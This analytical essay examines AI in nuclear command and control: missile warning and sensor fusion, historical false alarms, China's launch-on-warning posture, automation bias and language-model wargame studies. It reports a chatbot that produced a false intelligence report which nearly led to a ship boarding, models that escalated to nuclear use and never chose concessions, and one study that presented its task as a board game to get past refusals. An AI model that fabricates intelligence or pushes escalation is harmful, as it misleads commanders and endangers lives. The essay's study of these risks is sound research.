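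AI could also help track hypersonic gliders. A model that has learned how they manoeuvre could narrow the area where one might land and help join faint detections from different satellites into a single track. A narrower area could help a President tell whether the target is Washington or an airfield in Alaska. But there are far fewer recordings of foreign gliders than of ordinary missiles to train on, and a designer could program a new glider to fly differently.

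A model could also combine readings from different sensors, which engineers call sensor fusion. A faint infrared spot and a weak radar echo might each be unconvincing, but they could be good evidence of a missile if they appeared together at the right place and time. Finally, Agahi suggests using AI to look for unusual sensor readings that point to broken equipment. This seems like the safest use, since a mistake would often just send an engineer to check a working sensor. But during a real attack, the same mistake could lead officers to ignore a true warning.

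At least one funded American programme includes machine learning. In 2024 Northrop Grumman was developing software for the U.S. Space Force that uses an object's speed, shape and altitude to estimate whether it is a missile, which is meant to reduce false tracks. This work raises the American grade for attack warning from proposal to funded programme, although Agahi still considered the software's success uncertain in November 2026. In September 2026 the Pentagon's Defense Innovation Unit, which brings commercial technology into the armed forces, announced plans for AI that would connect data from satellites, radars and other intelligence sources.

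Much more money is going into the sensors. Hays lists new infrared satellites called Next-Generation OPIR, a "Tracking Layer" of many smaller satellites, a sensor for following hypersonic weapons, and a ground system called FORGE that is meant to improve data fusion. Data fusion is decades older than deep learning, so the term isn't evidence that FORGE uses a trained model. Saltini and colleagues think it is reasonable to expect AI-driven fusion, but they acknowledge that they inferred this from public documents.

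Certification may slow the adoption of AI. The current infrared satellites have passed a formal certification process to show that they introduce no ambiguity or error into nuclear command. Many newer satellites have not, and Hays asks how officers should weigh their lower-quality data against data from certified satellites.

Trained models may be used to warn of short-range attacks on troops and bases before they are used to warn of attacks on the United States. According to the manual, regional commanders accept more false reports in return for speed, since a false alarm mostly sends people to shelters. Warning of an attack on the United States is supposed to be unambiguous. But both kinds of warning depend on the same satellites and share some ground equipment, so software that works well for regional warning would be easy to extend to national warning.

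### The false alarms of 1979, 1980 and 1983

On 9 November 1979 the computers at NORAD, the joint American and Canadian command that warns of attacks on North America, showed a large Soviet attack. A technician had mistakenly loaded a training tape, according to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *A Nuclear False Alarm that Looked Exactly Like the Real Thing*. PBS's *False Alarms in the Nuclear Age* adds that neither the radars nor the satellites showed any sign of an attack, so officers cancelled the alert. Fairly calm relations with the Soviet Union made it easier to doubt the warning.

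A trained model would probably have made this alarm worse. The tape imitated a Soviet attack, and engineers would have to train a model on very similar imitations, so the tape might have resembled the model's training data more closely than a real attack would. A comparison with the sensors exposed the error, and that check needs no machine learning. The Air Force responded by building a separate test centre for $16 million, according to *NORAD's Missile Warning System* (1981), a review by GAO, Congress's audit office.

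The next serious alarm started at 2:26 a.m. on 3 June 1980. A display at Strategic Air Command, which then controlled the bombers and land-based missiles, showed two missiles coming from submarines, and eighteen seconds later more appeared. Officers telephoned NORAD, which had no sign of a launch. Bomber crews started their engines anyway. The display cleared and then showed intercontinental missiles, while a display at the Pentagon showed something different. The Pacific airborne command post took off after NORAD's commander had confirmed there was no threat.

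Officers realised within minutes that the data were wrong, because the sensors had detected nothing, the numbers followed no sensible pattern, and the command posts disagreed. A faulty circuit had been writing 2s at random into messages that should have contained zeros. Three days later engineers reproduced the fault while looking for it, and bomber crews had to start their engines again. GAO counts this second incident as another threat assessment conference, which Hart and Goldwater leave out.

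The 1980 false alarms came from a faulty chip in the equipment that sent out NORAD's results, so better recognition of missile plumes would not have prevented them. GAO later testified that the chip cost 46 cents. A model that looked for strange messages would probably have noticed the stray 2s, but the officers noticed them too. NORAD made simpler repairs. It added software to check that each outgoing message matched the original, and it stopped using blank attack reports to test its communication lines.

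It is uncertain how close these alarms came to reaching the President. The National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* dates a call that woke Zbigniew Brzezinski, President Carter's national security adviser, to November 1979, and reports that Brzezinski was about to telephone Carter when the correction came. A newspaper article archived by News Sniffer attributes the same call to the 1980 chip failure, and the early hour fits June 1980 well. Hart and Goldwater insisted that the June alarms had not brought the United States close to nuclear war, but GAO's testimony described the forces as having come "uncomfortably close to premature reactions".

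The Soviet alarm of 26 September 1983 was a different kind of error, in which sunlight on high clouds set off the infrared sensors of early-warning satellites. The designers had not foreseen this alignment of sun, clouds and satellites. The system reported a launch from the United States and then more, up to five missiles in all. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, reported a false alarm. He later explained that a real attack was unlikely to begin with only five missiles, that the system was new, and that ground radars had not confirmed the launches.

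Here a trained model could well have helped, because it can learn from examples to tell sunlight from a plume. But the engineers would have needed recordings of that alignment, and the satellites had not been working for long. Without those recordings, a model could have made the same mistake with high confidence. An infrared classifier also could not have used Petrov's argument about five missiles, which depends on knowing why anyone would start a nuclear war. A modern language model could easily produce that argument, but it would be doing a different job from the classifier.

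### What a second sensor is worth

Suppose one suspicious event in 100,000 is a real attack, and a sensor catches 99.9% of attacks and wrongly flags 0.1% of harmless events. These numbers are invented, but the false alarm rate is not absurd. In the period Hart and Goldwater studied, about one conference in a thousand went as far as a threat assessment.

By Bayes' theorem, the chance that an alarm is real is *pd* / (*pd* + (1 − *p*)*f*), where *p* is the prior chance of an attack, *d* is the share of attacks that the sensor detects, and *f* is the share of harmless events that it flags. With these numbers, the chance is about 1%.

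Suppose a sensor is right 99.9% of the time, and 1,000 out of 100 million suspicious events are attacks. The sensor flags 999 of the attacks, but it also flags about 100,000 harmless events because harmless events are so much more common. Only about one alarm in a hundred is real.

A second sensor that has the same error rates and fails for unrelated reasons would confirm 998 of the 999 attacks that the first sensor flagged, but only about 100 of the 100,000 false alarms. When both sensors give an alarm, the chance of a real attack is therefore 998 in 1,098, or about 91%.

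If one model instead processes the data from both sensors, and whatever causes a false alarm in the infrared data also causes one in the radar data, the second alarm rules out none of the 100,000 false alarms. The chance that an attack is real stays near 1%. The screen still shows two confirmations, so officers who believed they were independent would put that chance at about 91%.

A second check with independent errors removes 999 of every 1,000 false alarms, so even a small overlap in errors does damage. If the model repeats just one mistake in a hundred, about 1,000 false alarms survive the second check alongside the 998 real ones, and the chance that a surviving alarm is a real attack falls from 91% to 50%.

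Dual phenomenology therefore has to cover the software as well as the sensors. One way to preserve it is to have separate teams train a model for each sensor, using different data, and to show officers both results before any combined estimate. The combined estimate could still help them track missiles, as long as nobody counted it as further confirmation. But two models that learned from the same simulator could have the same blind spot, even if they shared no code.

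If officers believe an attack only when both independent sensors detect it, they miss about two attacks in a thousand instead of one. A government that fears a surprise attack more than a false alarm may decide that having fewer false alarms doesn't justify missing more attacks.

The prior also changes with politics. Blair (2007) wrote that Russia and the United States normally ran a somewhat lower risk of launching on false warning because they were more willing to discount signs of an attack, but that the risk would spike in a nuclear confrontation. If a crisis raised the prior from one in 100,000 to one in 1,000, a single alarm in the example would mean a 50% chance of attack. Officers could reasonably take that alarm more seriously, but a crisis also produces more harmless events, such as missile units leaving their bases, so the old false alarm rate may no longer hold. If a fused model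 already accounted for the political situation, officers who adjusted for it again would count the same evidence twice.

### Training data and deception

Engineers have many recordings of launches, including missile tests, space rockets and several recent wars, but none of a large nuclear attack. A program that always reported "no attack" would have a perfect record so far, so a model's accuracy on past events is very weak evidence of how well it would detect a nuclear attack.

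The usual remedy is synthetic data. A physics program calculates how a plume would look to a particular satellite, adds clouds, sunlight and sensor noise, and repeats the calculation for many combinations of missiles, routes and weather. The engineers know which examples contain missiles, so nobody has to label them by hand. They can also check a simulated launch against a real one, which makes the method fairly trustworthy for single plumes, but much less so for an attack with hundreds of missiles, decoys and jamming.

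A model can also learn quirks of the simulator. For example, if the simulated noise is slightly too regular, the model may depend on that regularity and fail on real data. Engineers can test for such weaknesses by leaving one kind of event, such as sunlight on high clouds, out of the training data and then checking how the model responds to it, but they can't do this for events they haven't thought of.

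An adversary would also have some control over the training data. Much of what the United States knows about Russian and Chinese missiles comes from watching their tests, and the testing state decides what to fly and when. It could repeatedly test missiles that behave one way and keep a different behaviour for war. Chinese writers have raised the same worry in *PLA Daily*, the newspaper of the People's Liberation Army (PLA). China Brief's *Experts See Risk and Reward to Integrating AI in Nuclear Weapons* summarises their argument that an enemy could show or hide information according to how a model weighs it, and so lead the model to the wrong conclusion.

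An attacker would usually want to hide a real attack or flood the system with false tracks. A country has little reason to fake an attack on a nuclear power, because the retaliation would probably fall on the country itself. A third party that wanted two others to fight would have a reason, but faking a launch from the right place in both the infrared and radar data would be very hard. Corrupting the data after they left the sensors would be easier, and could produce a false picture much like the one in 1979. China Brief describes fears that someone could leak fabricated video of a country's leaders to another country's intelligence service, which might make a false alarm more believable.

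### China's early-warning counterstrike

China built its nuclear forces to survive an attack and retaliate afterwards, and it has promised since 1964 never to use nuclear weapons first. The Pentagon now believes that China wants the option of early-warning counterstrike, essentially launch on warning. Asia Times lists evidence from the Pentagon's December 2025 report, including new infrared satellites, large radars, and a December 2024 exercise in which Chinese crews fired several intercontinental missiles in quick succession from a training centre. According to Erickson (2025), the same report describes a historically rapid build-up, from more than 600 warheads to perhaps over 1,000 within the decade.

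The sensors and the exercise are good evidence that China can launch on warning, but weaker evidence that it has a settled policy of doing so. *Continuity and Change in China's Nuclear Posture* (2026), from the Center for Global Security Research at Lawrence Livermore, warns that China's secrecy has led some American officials to assume the worst, and that their predictions are possible but not necessarily the most likely. Launching on a true warning might be consistent with China's promise not to use nuclear weapons first, because China could argue that the enemy had already started the nuclear war. If the warning were false, China would have used nuclear weapons first by accident.

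Chinese interest in using AI to detect missile attacks stems partly from the amount of data commanders may face. Authors quoted by China Brief argue that this data could overwhelm commanders, and that AI could screen it, separate real warnings from false ones and leave more time to decide. Others object that the nuclear field has too little good training data and that enemies could deceive the models.

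*Experts Indicate Evolving Safeguards for Early Warning Counterstrike Posture* (Richter and Tom, 2026) reports that a 2018 analysis of 904 Chinese technical writings on AI found that the writers, unlike American military analysts, worried mainly about missed attacks. This concern makes some sense for a country with a smaller arsenal. If the United States missed an attack, its submarines could still retaliate, whereas China has had more reason to fear losing most of its weapons at once. But the same concern encourages engineers to make a detector more sensitive, and to count a strong signal from one sensor even when the other detects nothing.

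Other signs suggest that China values speed. An official at a research academy of the Rocket Force, which operates China's land-based missiles, won praise for removing security measures that slowed command and control. Researchers associated with a missile test complex at Korla in Xinjiang have designed a system to combine data from several sensors and recognise ballistic missiles faster and more automatically. Other researchers with PLA ties have used AI-assisted models to combine data into a single result. Richter and Tom fear that officers short of time would rely on such a result instead of waiting for confirmation from two separate systems. They conclude that China probably lacks this safeguard, known as dual phenomenology, although its satellites and radars would make it possible.

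That conclusion is plausible but relies heavily on what the sources leave out. Technical journals cover technical remedies, and the rules for authorising a nuclear strike are presumably secret. The same journals include several studies of how to suppress false alarms in infrared satellites, so Chinese researchers clearly take the problem seriously. A 2021 article in *PLA Daily* also cited the alarms of 1980 and 1983 as reasons not to automate retaliation. Richter and Tom think the question is difficult to judge with high confidence, and they name evidence that would change their view, such as separate algorithms for each kind of sensor or more discussion of false alarms by political leaders.

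### Whether better warning buys time

The best argument for AI in warning is that it could leave more time for thought. The Institute for Defense Analyses, which does research for the American government, suggested that new sensors, or better use of data from existing ones, could reduce the time pressure on a President. Hays likewise thinks well-designed AI could make warnings clearer and allow longer conferences with more decision makers. In Blair's timeline, cutting the first assessment from three minutes to one would give the President nine minutes instead of seven, if everything else stayed the same.

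Software can't speed up every step. Ground radars can't detect the missiles until they rise above the horizon, so radar confirmation will not come before about the tenth minute. Tracking Layer satellites could follow the missiles earlier. But they also use infrared, so they would be a less independent check than radar, even though they look from different positions.

However, leaders may not use the extra minutes to think. Commanders could use them to brief the President sooner, before radar confirmation, or to get more missiles out of their silos before the first explosions. A President who received a high-confidence warning in the second minute might also feel expected to respond quickly. The warning manual contains a small example of speed taking priority over caution. In peacetime, an operator must take two separate actions to release a report of a regional missile attack. In a crisis,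 when a mistaken report would do the most harm, the site commander may reduce this to one.

China's case strengthens the reply. Without satellites and radars, its leaders would have had to wait for explosions before retaliating, so a false alarm from a satellite could not have led them to launch. Better warning gives them the option to act about half an hour earlier. For the United States, which has had that option for decades, a more accurate system could still be an improvement if it keeps the two sensors independent and officers use the time it saves to check the warning.

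Countries could also gain far more time without AI by taking missiles off high alert, as Blair (2007) proposed, so that crews could not fire them within minutes of receiving an order. A trained model might save a President two minutes, while a missile that takes hours to prepare would leave time to find out whether anything had exploded. But an enemy might strike during those hours, or two countries in a crisis might race to put their missiles back on alert. A country with submarines safely at sea has less to fear from such a strike but would still have to worry about the race.

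## Analysing intelligence and advising commanders

A warning system has minutes to classify a missile, but most of what leaders believe about an adversary comes from slower work by analysts and planners, who spend hours or months working out what the other side has, where it is and how to respond. Much of this work is reading and writing, which language models do well, so AI could enter it more easily than any other part of nuclear command.

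The table lists the main jobs and gives each the firmest grade that the American evidence supports. "General military" again marks tools that nobody has described as having a nuclear role.

| Job | What the software takes in | What it gives out | Who acts on it | Grade |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summarising intelligence | Intercepts, news, shipping records, earlier reports | A summary or a draft report | Analysts, then the commanders who read them | In service (general military) |
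| Finding mobile launchers | Satellite and drone images | Marked locations with a score for each | Image analysts and targeting staff | Funded programme |
| Finding submarines | Recordings from underwater microphones | A likely type and position | Crews of patrol aircraft | Funded programme |
| Updating strike plans | Lists of targets, weapons and flight times | An assignment of weapons to targets | Planners at Strategic Command | Proposal |
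| Wargaming | A scenario, rules and a role to play | Moves and the reasons for them | Planners and instructors | Research demonstration, by outside researchers |
| Drafting options | The situation, existing plans and a commander's aims | A short list of courses of action | Commanders and, in the end, the President | Proposal; funded programme (general military) |

### A false report about a Chinese ship

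In December 2025 the Pentagon opened GenAI.mil, a website that gives its staff commercial chatbots for unclassified work. We therefore grade summarising as "in service" for the armed forces in general. A month later Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced a strategy to make the military "AI-first", with decision support for everything from planning campaigns to carrying out strikes.

By spring 2026, during the American war with Iran, a chatbot had helped to produce a report that could have caused a clash with China. According to the report, a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying parts for a nuclear weapons programme. CNN revealed on 18 September that this was false, in a story by Lillis and Cohen (2026), *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report*. Schuler (2026), in *AI Error Nearly Triggered U.S. Intercept of Chinese Ship, CNN Reports*, summarises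 how it happened:

1. An analyst at Special Operations Command asked a chatbot about intelligence related to the ship's manifest, its list of cargo.
2. The chatbot combined public information with classified intercepts and misidentified the cargo.
3. The analyst used AI again to turn the findings into a standard intelligence report, which then circulated within the military.
4. Commanders prepared to intercept the ship. Aircraft took off, and armed personnel got ready to board.
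5. Officials looked more closely at the intelligence behind the report, discovered the mistake and called off the operation.

CNN had four anonymous sources, one of whom said the report "almost started a war". The story has not been officially confirmed. The Straits Times' *Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship* (2026) reports that neither the Pentagon nor Central Command, which runs American operations in the Middle East, commented. CNN could not establish what the ship was carrying.

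It also leaves open whether the chatbot invented something or drew a bad conclusion from an ambiguous manifest. A human analyst could also have misread the manifest, since many pumps, valves and metal tubes have both nuclear and ordinary industrial uses. The third step is more specific to AI. Officers who receive a report with the usual format and phrasing reasonably assume that somebody did the work behind it, but a language model can produce such a report in seconds whether or not anyone has.

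The check that succeeded was an old one, in which people compared the conclusion with the evidence, but it succeeded only after aircraft were in the air. Officials had time to look again because boarding a ship takes hours to arrange, whereas a President with seven minutes to decide could not ask for the original intercepts.

Three senior Democratic senators, Mark Warner, Jack Reed and Chris Coons, called for inspectors general to investigate. IANS's *Senators seek probe of US military AI failures* (2026) quotes their letter, which also cites reports that an AI targeting platform used outdated geographical data in a strike on Minab, in Iran. The senators wanted standards to keep AI errors out of finished intelligence reports, particularly any that might be "the impetus for a kinetic action against a nuclear-armed adversary". They also criticised the administration for revoking National Security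 Memorandum 25, President Biden's policy on AI in national security. A 2024 framework accompanying the memorandum had required agencies to warn readers clearly when circulating analysis based solely on AI output. Such a warning might have prompted someone to check the ship report before the aircraft took off. CNN found no single standard for verifying AI-generated information across the military and the intelligence agencies.

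### Automation bias

The officers who acted on the ship report may not have known that AI had written it. But people tend to accept a machine's output without enough checking even when they know they are using a machine. Psychologists call this automation bias and have measured it since the 1990s.

In 1999, Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick gave 80 students a simulated flying task. All the students had gauges that never failed and were always in view, and half also had a computer aid that was usually right. When the aid failed to flag a problem that the gauges showed, the students who had it missed the problem 41% of the time, compared with 3% for students with only the gauges. When the aid wrongly prompted an action, about 65% of the students' responses followed it, although the gauges contradicted it.

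Students in a laboratory have little at stake, but Mosier and Skitka found similar mistakes among professional pilots. A similar mistake occurred in war in March 2003, when an American Patriot air defence battery shot down a British Tornado returning from a mission over Iraq, killing both crew members. The Patriot's software had classified the aircraft as a missile. A British inquiry found that the battery's crew, who were in the loop, had about a minute to decide whether to fire.

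The two kinds of error in the 1999 experiment correspond to different dangers in intelligence work. If software flags a harmless ship, somebody may at least check the flag. But when a summary of 400 intercepts leaves out the one that mattered, the reader could discover the omission only by reading the intercepts, which would cancel the time the summary saved.

### Strike plans and lists of options

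Assigning weapons to targets is partly arithmetic. If each warhead has an 80% chance of destroying a silo and the warheads fail independently, two of them have a 96% chance. If a planner gives a target the value *v* and sends *n* such warheads, each with a chance *p* of destroying it, the value expected to survive is *v*(1 − *p*)ⁿ. The planner wants to minimise the total across all targets without using more weapons than the force has or letting one explosion destroy the next incoming warhead. Ordinary optimisation software handles this kind of problem, and planners had computers for it during the Cold War.

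A language model would add little to the arithmetic, but it could help more with the step before, when staff turn a leader's wishes into constraints a computer can use. Suppose a President asks for a plan that "spares the cities". Someone has to decide how far from a city a target must be, how large a town counts as a city, and whether an airport on the outskirts is part of one. A staff officer who isn't sure can ask, but a model might choose ten kilometres without asking and produce a finished plan within a minute. The number could easily go unnoticed, because the map the President sees is produced several steps later.

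No public evidence shows a nuclear-armed state using a trained model for this job. General Cotton's 2025 testimony about accelerating human decisions is evidence of a proposal, and Hegseth's strategy shows that the Pentagon is paying for similar tools in conventional war. The evidence for using models to draft options gets the same grades. A model's tendencies could matter most when it drafts options, and several researchers have tried to measure them.

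### Language models in simulated nuclear crises

Most of this work grew out of a 2024 experiment, now dated, in which Juan-Pablo Rivera and colleagues tested five language models, including GPT-4 and Claude 2. In each simulation, copies of one model ran eight invented countries for fourteen turns. Most of the models escalated, often suddenly and unpredictably, and in rare cases they used nuclear weapons. The most violent was a version of GPT-4 without the usual training to follow instructions and avoid harm. A military would be unlikely to choose such a model as an adviser.

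Kenneth Payne, who studies strategy at King's College London, used much newer models and a more elaborate game. Payne (2026), in *AI Arms and Influence*, had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of two fictional nuclear superpowers. There were 21 games. Each pair of models met six times, and each model played one game against a copy of itself. Nine games were open-ended, with a limit of 40 turns, and the other twelve had a deadline that the models knew about. A turn went as follows:

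1. Each model assessed the situation and predicted the opponent's next action.
2. Each chose a public signal and a private action, which did not have to match. Both sides moved at once.
3. The actions came from a list of 30, described in words, which ran from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war.
4. Occasionally the program replaced an action with a more violent one. Only the side that had suffered this accident knew it was one.

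At least one side used tactical (battlefield) nuclear weapons in 95% of the games, and 76% of the games reached threats of strategic nuclear attack. Claude used tactical weapons in 86% of its games, Gemini in 79% and GPT-5.2 in 64%. GPT-5.2 used them in 17% of its open-ended games but in every game with a deadline. Opponents de-escalated after only 25% of nuclear threats and attacks.

(A second 95% has caused some confusion. King's College London's *King's study finds AI chose nuclear signalling in 95% of simulated crises* (2026) refers to threats. Payne reports that both sides made nuclear signals in 95% of the games, and separately that 95% of the games saw tactical use.)

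All-out nuclear war happened three times, but only Gemini chose it deliberately, by the fourth turn of a game about fear of a first strike. In the other two cases GPT-5.2 chose a final warning and a wider nuclear campaign, and the accident rule raised both to all-out war. *Strategic nuclear war twice as likely to occur by accident*, a post on the forum LessWrong, criticises Payne for describing GPT-5.2 as willing to go that far. It also points out that both games ended immediately, so neither side could respond to the news that the attack was unintended. The criticism is fair. Payne reports the accidents openly, but a reader who saw only the totals would think GPT-5.2 was the most reckless of the three models.

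*I'm Sorry, Dave. I'm Afraid I Can't De-escalate* (Panda and Reddie, 2026) notes that such experiments have produced alarming headlines about "bloodthirsty" AI, but there are good reasons to discount them. Every game in Payne's experiment ended with a winner, so a model that played to win was doing roughly what the rules required, and no real lives were at stake. Some prompts encouraged boldness, for instance by telling a rising power that its opportunity might not come again. No humans played the same scenarios, so we don't know whether graduate students given the same instructions would have held back. There were also only twelve games. Each deadline belonged to a particular scenario, so its effect can't be fully separated from that of the story around it, as Payne acknowledges.

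Two studies from August 2026 show how much the set-up matters. In *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?*, Touchent (2026) asked nine models for a single decision in the last round of a contest between two fictional countries. Only the side the model advised had nuclear weapons, and launching them guaranteed victory without retaliation. The prompt did not mention civilians or ethics. Touchent presented the task as a board game because several models, Claude Sonnet in particular, refused when asked directly about a nuclear strike.

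Touchent ran each version 30 times. With English prompts, GPT-5.2 recommended a launch every time, even when its side was already certain to win. Claude Opus 4.6 never recommended one when its side was level or ahead, but did in 90% of runs when its side would otherwise lose. Claude Sonnet 4.6 recommended a needless launch in 40% of runs in English and in none in Japanese. When Touchent added an instruction to the English prompt telling Sonnet to do all its reasoning in English, the rate rose from 40% to 93%. With an instruction to reason in Japanese instead, it was 37%. The strategic situation was the same in all these versions, so the model's advice partly depended on how the prompt was written.

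*The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to the work of a real staff. Researchers from CSIS and the company Scale AI wrote 151 scenarios and asked eight models to recommend one of a few courses of action to a named country. They asked every question five times, with the options in random order, and collected about 380,000 answers. In the 76 scenarios about escalation, the options were no escalation, threatening conventional force, using conventional force, threatening nuclear force and using nuclear force.

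Every model recommended using nuclear weapons in less than 2% of its answers, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 never did. The models recommended nuclear threats much more often, in 8% to 22% of answers depending on the model. They chose one of the two nuclear options in 31% of answers when advising North Korea and in about 10% when advising the United States. This difference may reflect a prejudice absorbed from the training text or real differences in doctrine, and the experiment can't show which.

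GPT-5.2 took part in all three of the 2026 experiments. It recommended a launch in every English run of Touchent's game, used tactical nuclear weapons in about two-thirds of Payne's runs, and hardly ever recommended nuclear use in Jensen and colleagues' experiment. How often it chooses nuclear weapons depends on whether there is something to win, whether the other side can retaliate, and what other options it is given. Developers have since released newer models, which may behave differently.

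### What a game can show about an adviser

No government has proposed letting any of these models authorise a nuclear launch. "No one is giving a chatbot the keys to missile silos," Payne told Axios (*AI really likes using nuclear weapons in simulated war scenarios*, 2026), but he added that militaries already use such models to advise human strategists. A game in which the model plays the leader can't show how often a human leader would follow its advice. To find out, researchers would have to compare the decisions officers make when working through a crisis with and without the model. Jensen and colleagues recommend studies of this kind.

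For judging AI advice, the games' most useful finding is probably the one about concessions rather than the one about nuclear weapons. Eight of the 30 actions in Payne's game were concessions, ranging from a minimal one to complete surrender. No model chose any of them in any game, even when it was losing badly. If a model with that tendency drafted four options for a President, an officer would certainly notice a proposal to bomb a capital and could cross it out, but might well not notice that all four were forms of pressure and that none offered to withdraw some troops.

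Jensen and colleagues found something similar when they gave the models a "none of the above" choice in a small sample. The models chose it in 19% of answers about escalation and 39% of other answers, usually to combine options or attach conditions. The fixed list had excluded these answers. It also had no option to ask for more information, which is often the best advice in the first hour of a crisis.

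The other finding that applies here is that the models' answers were unstable. All five runs agreed on only 43% of the escalation questions. On 24% of the questions, the same model recommended a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear option in others. DeepSeek-V3.2 did this on 42% of the questions. A commander normally asks once and would not know that asking again might have produced the opposite advice.

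### Whether approval is a decision

The main objection to AI in this work is that a person may decide very little when approving options shaped by a machine. A President who is given three plans can refuse all of them, but can't choose a fourth that nobody wrote. If software has also selected the intelligence, estimated the adversary's intentions and ranked the plans, the President's only control over the decision is the ability to pick a different plan or refuse them all.

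Defenders can reply, with some force, that this has always been true. Presidents have never read raw intercepts, and their aides have always decided which options to present, sometimes by putting the one they favoured between two obviously bad ones. Human advisers are also tired, ambitious and often wrong, and the reply is stronger if the alternative to a model's summary is one written by an exhausted officer. But the Secretary of State, the generals and the intelligence agencies have separate staffs and often dislike each other's conclusions, and a President can learn a lot from their disagreement. If they all draft with the same model, they could arrive at the meeting with the same mistake and treat their agreement as confirmation.

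Independent channels address this directly, as they do for warning sensors. One team works with the model, another works from the original evidence without seeing the model's answer, and the two compare results before anyone briefs a commander. An improvised version of this check stopped the boarding in the Chinese ship case. The check requires extra people and time, so a military that adopted AI to save both will be tempted to drop the second team. Planners have enough time to do the check properly in peacetime, when they prepare most of the options for nuclear use.

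Training helps less than commanders might hope. In a 2024 study of 9,000 adults in nine countries, Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn asked people to identify aircraft with advice from an AI system or a human analyst. People who knew nothing about AI tended to distrust it, people who knew a little relied on it too much, and the bias levelled off among those who knew the most. A short course could therefore shift officers from distrusting AI to relying on it too much. It would be better to have officers practise with a tool designed to make occasional errors, so that they get used to catching them, though the errors would have to be as plausible as real ones.

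Another remedy is for the software to attach a confidence level to each claim. This is useful if the levels are calibrated, so that about 90% of the claims rated at 90% turn out to be true. Developers can check calibration for tank recognition by comparing thousands of answers with the truth. They can't do so for a claim such as "the adversary is preparing to use nuclear weapons", because there are almost no cases to check. Asking the same question several times is a rough substitute, since an answer that changes is fragile. But consistency is much weaker evidence that an answer is sound. Gemini 3.1 Pro was the most consistent model on the escalation questions that Jensen and colleagues asked, and it also recommended nuclear use most often.

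The most cautious remedy is to keep such tools out of the nuclear chain. A government could do this for drafting nuclear options and updating strike plans, because a small number of people do that work on a few closed networks. Keeping AI out of the intelligence behind those plans would be far harder. The analyst who asked about the ship worked for Special Operations Command, not for the nuclear forces, and the report reached its readers through normal channels. A similar report could end up in a briefing at Strategic Command without anyone there having used a chatbot. A rule against AI in nuclear command would therefore need a second rule, requiring every report to carry a record of which parts a model produced and what evidence it used. This second rule seems the easiest of the remedies to adopt, and it would also help the independent team see where to look.

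### Finding launchers and submarines

AI could also unsettle nuclear deterrence without being built into any nuclear system, by finding weapons that the other side depends on hiding. China, Russia and North Korea keep some of their missiles on trucks that move between garages, tunnels and forests. Such trucks have been very hard to find. In the 1991 Gulf War, coalition aircraft flew about 1,500 sorties against Iraq's mobile Scud launchers, and the US Air Force's own survey afterwards could not confirm that they had destroyed any.

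Satellites now take far more pictures than people can examine, and trained models are well suited to finding trucks in them. Reuters reported in June 2018, citing officials and budget documents, that the Pentagon was funding secret research on AI to anticipate missile launches and track mobile launchers in North Korea and elsewhere. One programme had a proposed budget of $83 million. This evidence is enough to grade the use as a funded programme. Project Maven, which began in 2017 by applying image recognition to drone video, has been used in conventional operations for years. Early on, according to a Bloomberg report from February 2024, soldiers identified tanks correctly 84% of the time and Maven about 60%, falling below 30% in snow. Image recognition has improved since then, but missile crews have more reason than tank crews to use nets, decoys and bad weather to hide.

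Recognising a launcher is also not enough to destroy it, because the launcher keeps moving. Suppose it drives at 40 kilometres an hour, analysts need 30 minutes to study a picture, and a missile takes another 30 minutes to arrive. The launcher could then be anywhere within 40 kilometres, an area of about 5,000 square kilometres. If one warhead destroys any launcher within three kilometres, the attacker would need roughly 180 warheads to cover that area. Software that examines the picture instantly would halve the delay and reduce the number to about 45. If the missile also comes from nearby and takes only ten minutes, five would be enough. The real numbers would be lower, because launchers mostly stay on roads. The area grows with the square of the delay, so faster analysis could matter a great deal, but the attacker would also need missiles close by and satellites overhead at the right moment.

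A submarine is harder to find. Patrol aircraft drop floating microphones called sonobuoys, and a model can search the recordings for the faint, steady tones of pumps and propellers amid the noise of waves, whales and merchant ships. The aircraft's crew then decides where to drop more. In December 2023 the United States, Britain and Australia announced that they would put shared AI algorithms on their patrol aircraft to process sonobuoy data, so this too is a funded programme. They did not describe it as a way to hunt submarines that carry nuclear missiles, but sonobuoys can pick up sound from those submarines as well as from others.

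The size of the ocean still protects submarines. If a microphone can detect a quiet submarine ten kilometres away, covering a patrol area of five million square kilometres would take about 16,000 of them. Software that doubled the range would cut the number to 4,000, which is still a lot to keep working at sea. Following a submarine from its home port, or listening in the narrow waters it has to pass through, is more practical. In 2020 researchers at the Australian National University judged that the oceans were at least likely to become "transparent" by the 2050s, with AI as one of several contributing technologies. Their forecast concerns the next generation of submarines, some of which are already under construction.

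An attacker who hoped to escape retaliation would have to find nearly every launcher. If a country has 100 launchers and the attacker has a 95% chance of finding each, about five will probably survive. Even at 99%, the chance of finding them all is only about 37%, if the misses are independent. They probably wouldn't be if the attacker relied on a trained model to search. One good decoy design could fool the model everywhere, or one clue the defender overlooked, such as the way support vehicles park, could reveal the whole force. The attacker couldn't be sure beforehand which would happen, and that uncertainty should discourage an attack.

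It does little to reassure the defender, who can't inspect the other side's software and has to plan for the possibility that it works. Chinese planners might respond to American image recognition by building more missiles, sending launchers out of their garages earlier in a crisis, giving local commanders authority to fire, or relying more on launch on warning. Each makes sense as protection against a first strike but also makes an accidental or mistaken launch more likely. American analysts could then interpret launchers leaving their garages as preparation to attack. All of this could happen even if the image recognition didn't work well.

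Defenders can also use AI to plan routes that avoid satellite passes, design better decoys and watch their own forces for signs that give them away. Hiding may remain easier than finding, especially for submarines and for large countries with many roads and tunnels. North Korea has less land to hide in and fewer launchers, so better searching threatens it most.

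## Simulating detonations and designing warheads

Warhead designers have far too little data, unlike intelligence analysts, who have more than they can read. The United States no longer carries out nuclear explosive tests, the most direct way to check a change to a warhead, so its designers rely on simulation instead. Simulation is the part of nuclear weapons work with the strongest evidence of AI use.

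### Judging warheads without exploding them

*From Stewardship to Transformation* (Roberts, 2025) collects essays by the directors of the three American weapons laboratories (Los Alamos, Lawrence Livermore and Sandia). Thom Mason of Los Alamos counts 1,054 American nuclear tests between July 1945 and September 1992. Testing then gave way to stockpile stewardship, which uses simulation, laboratory experiments and inspection to keep warheads safe and reliable. The directors rely on it for their yearly judgement of the arsenal.

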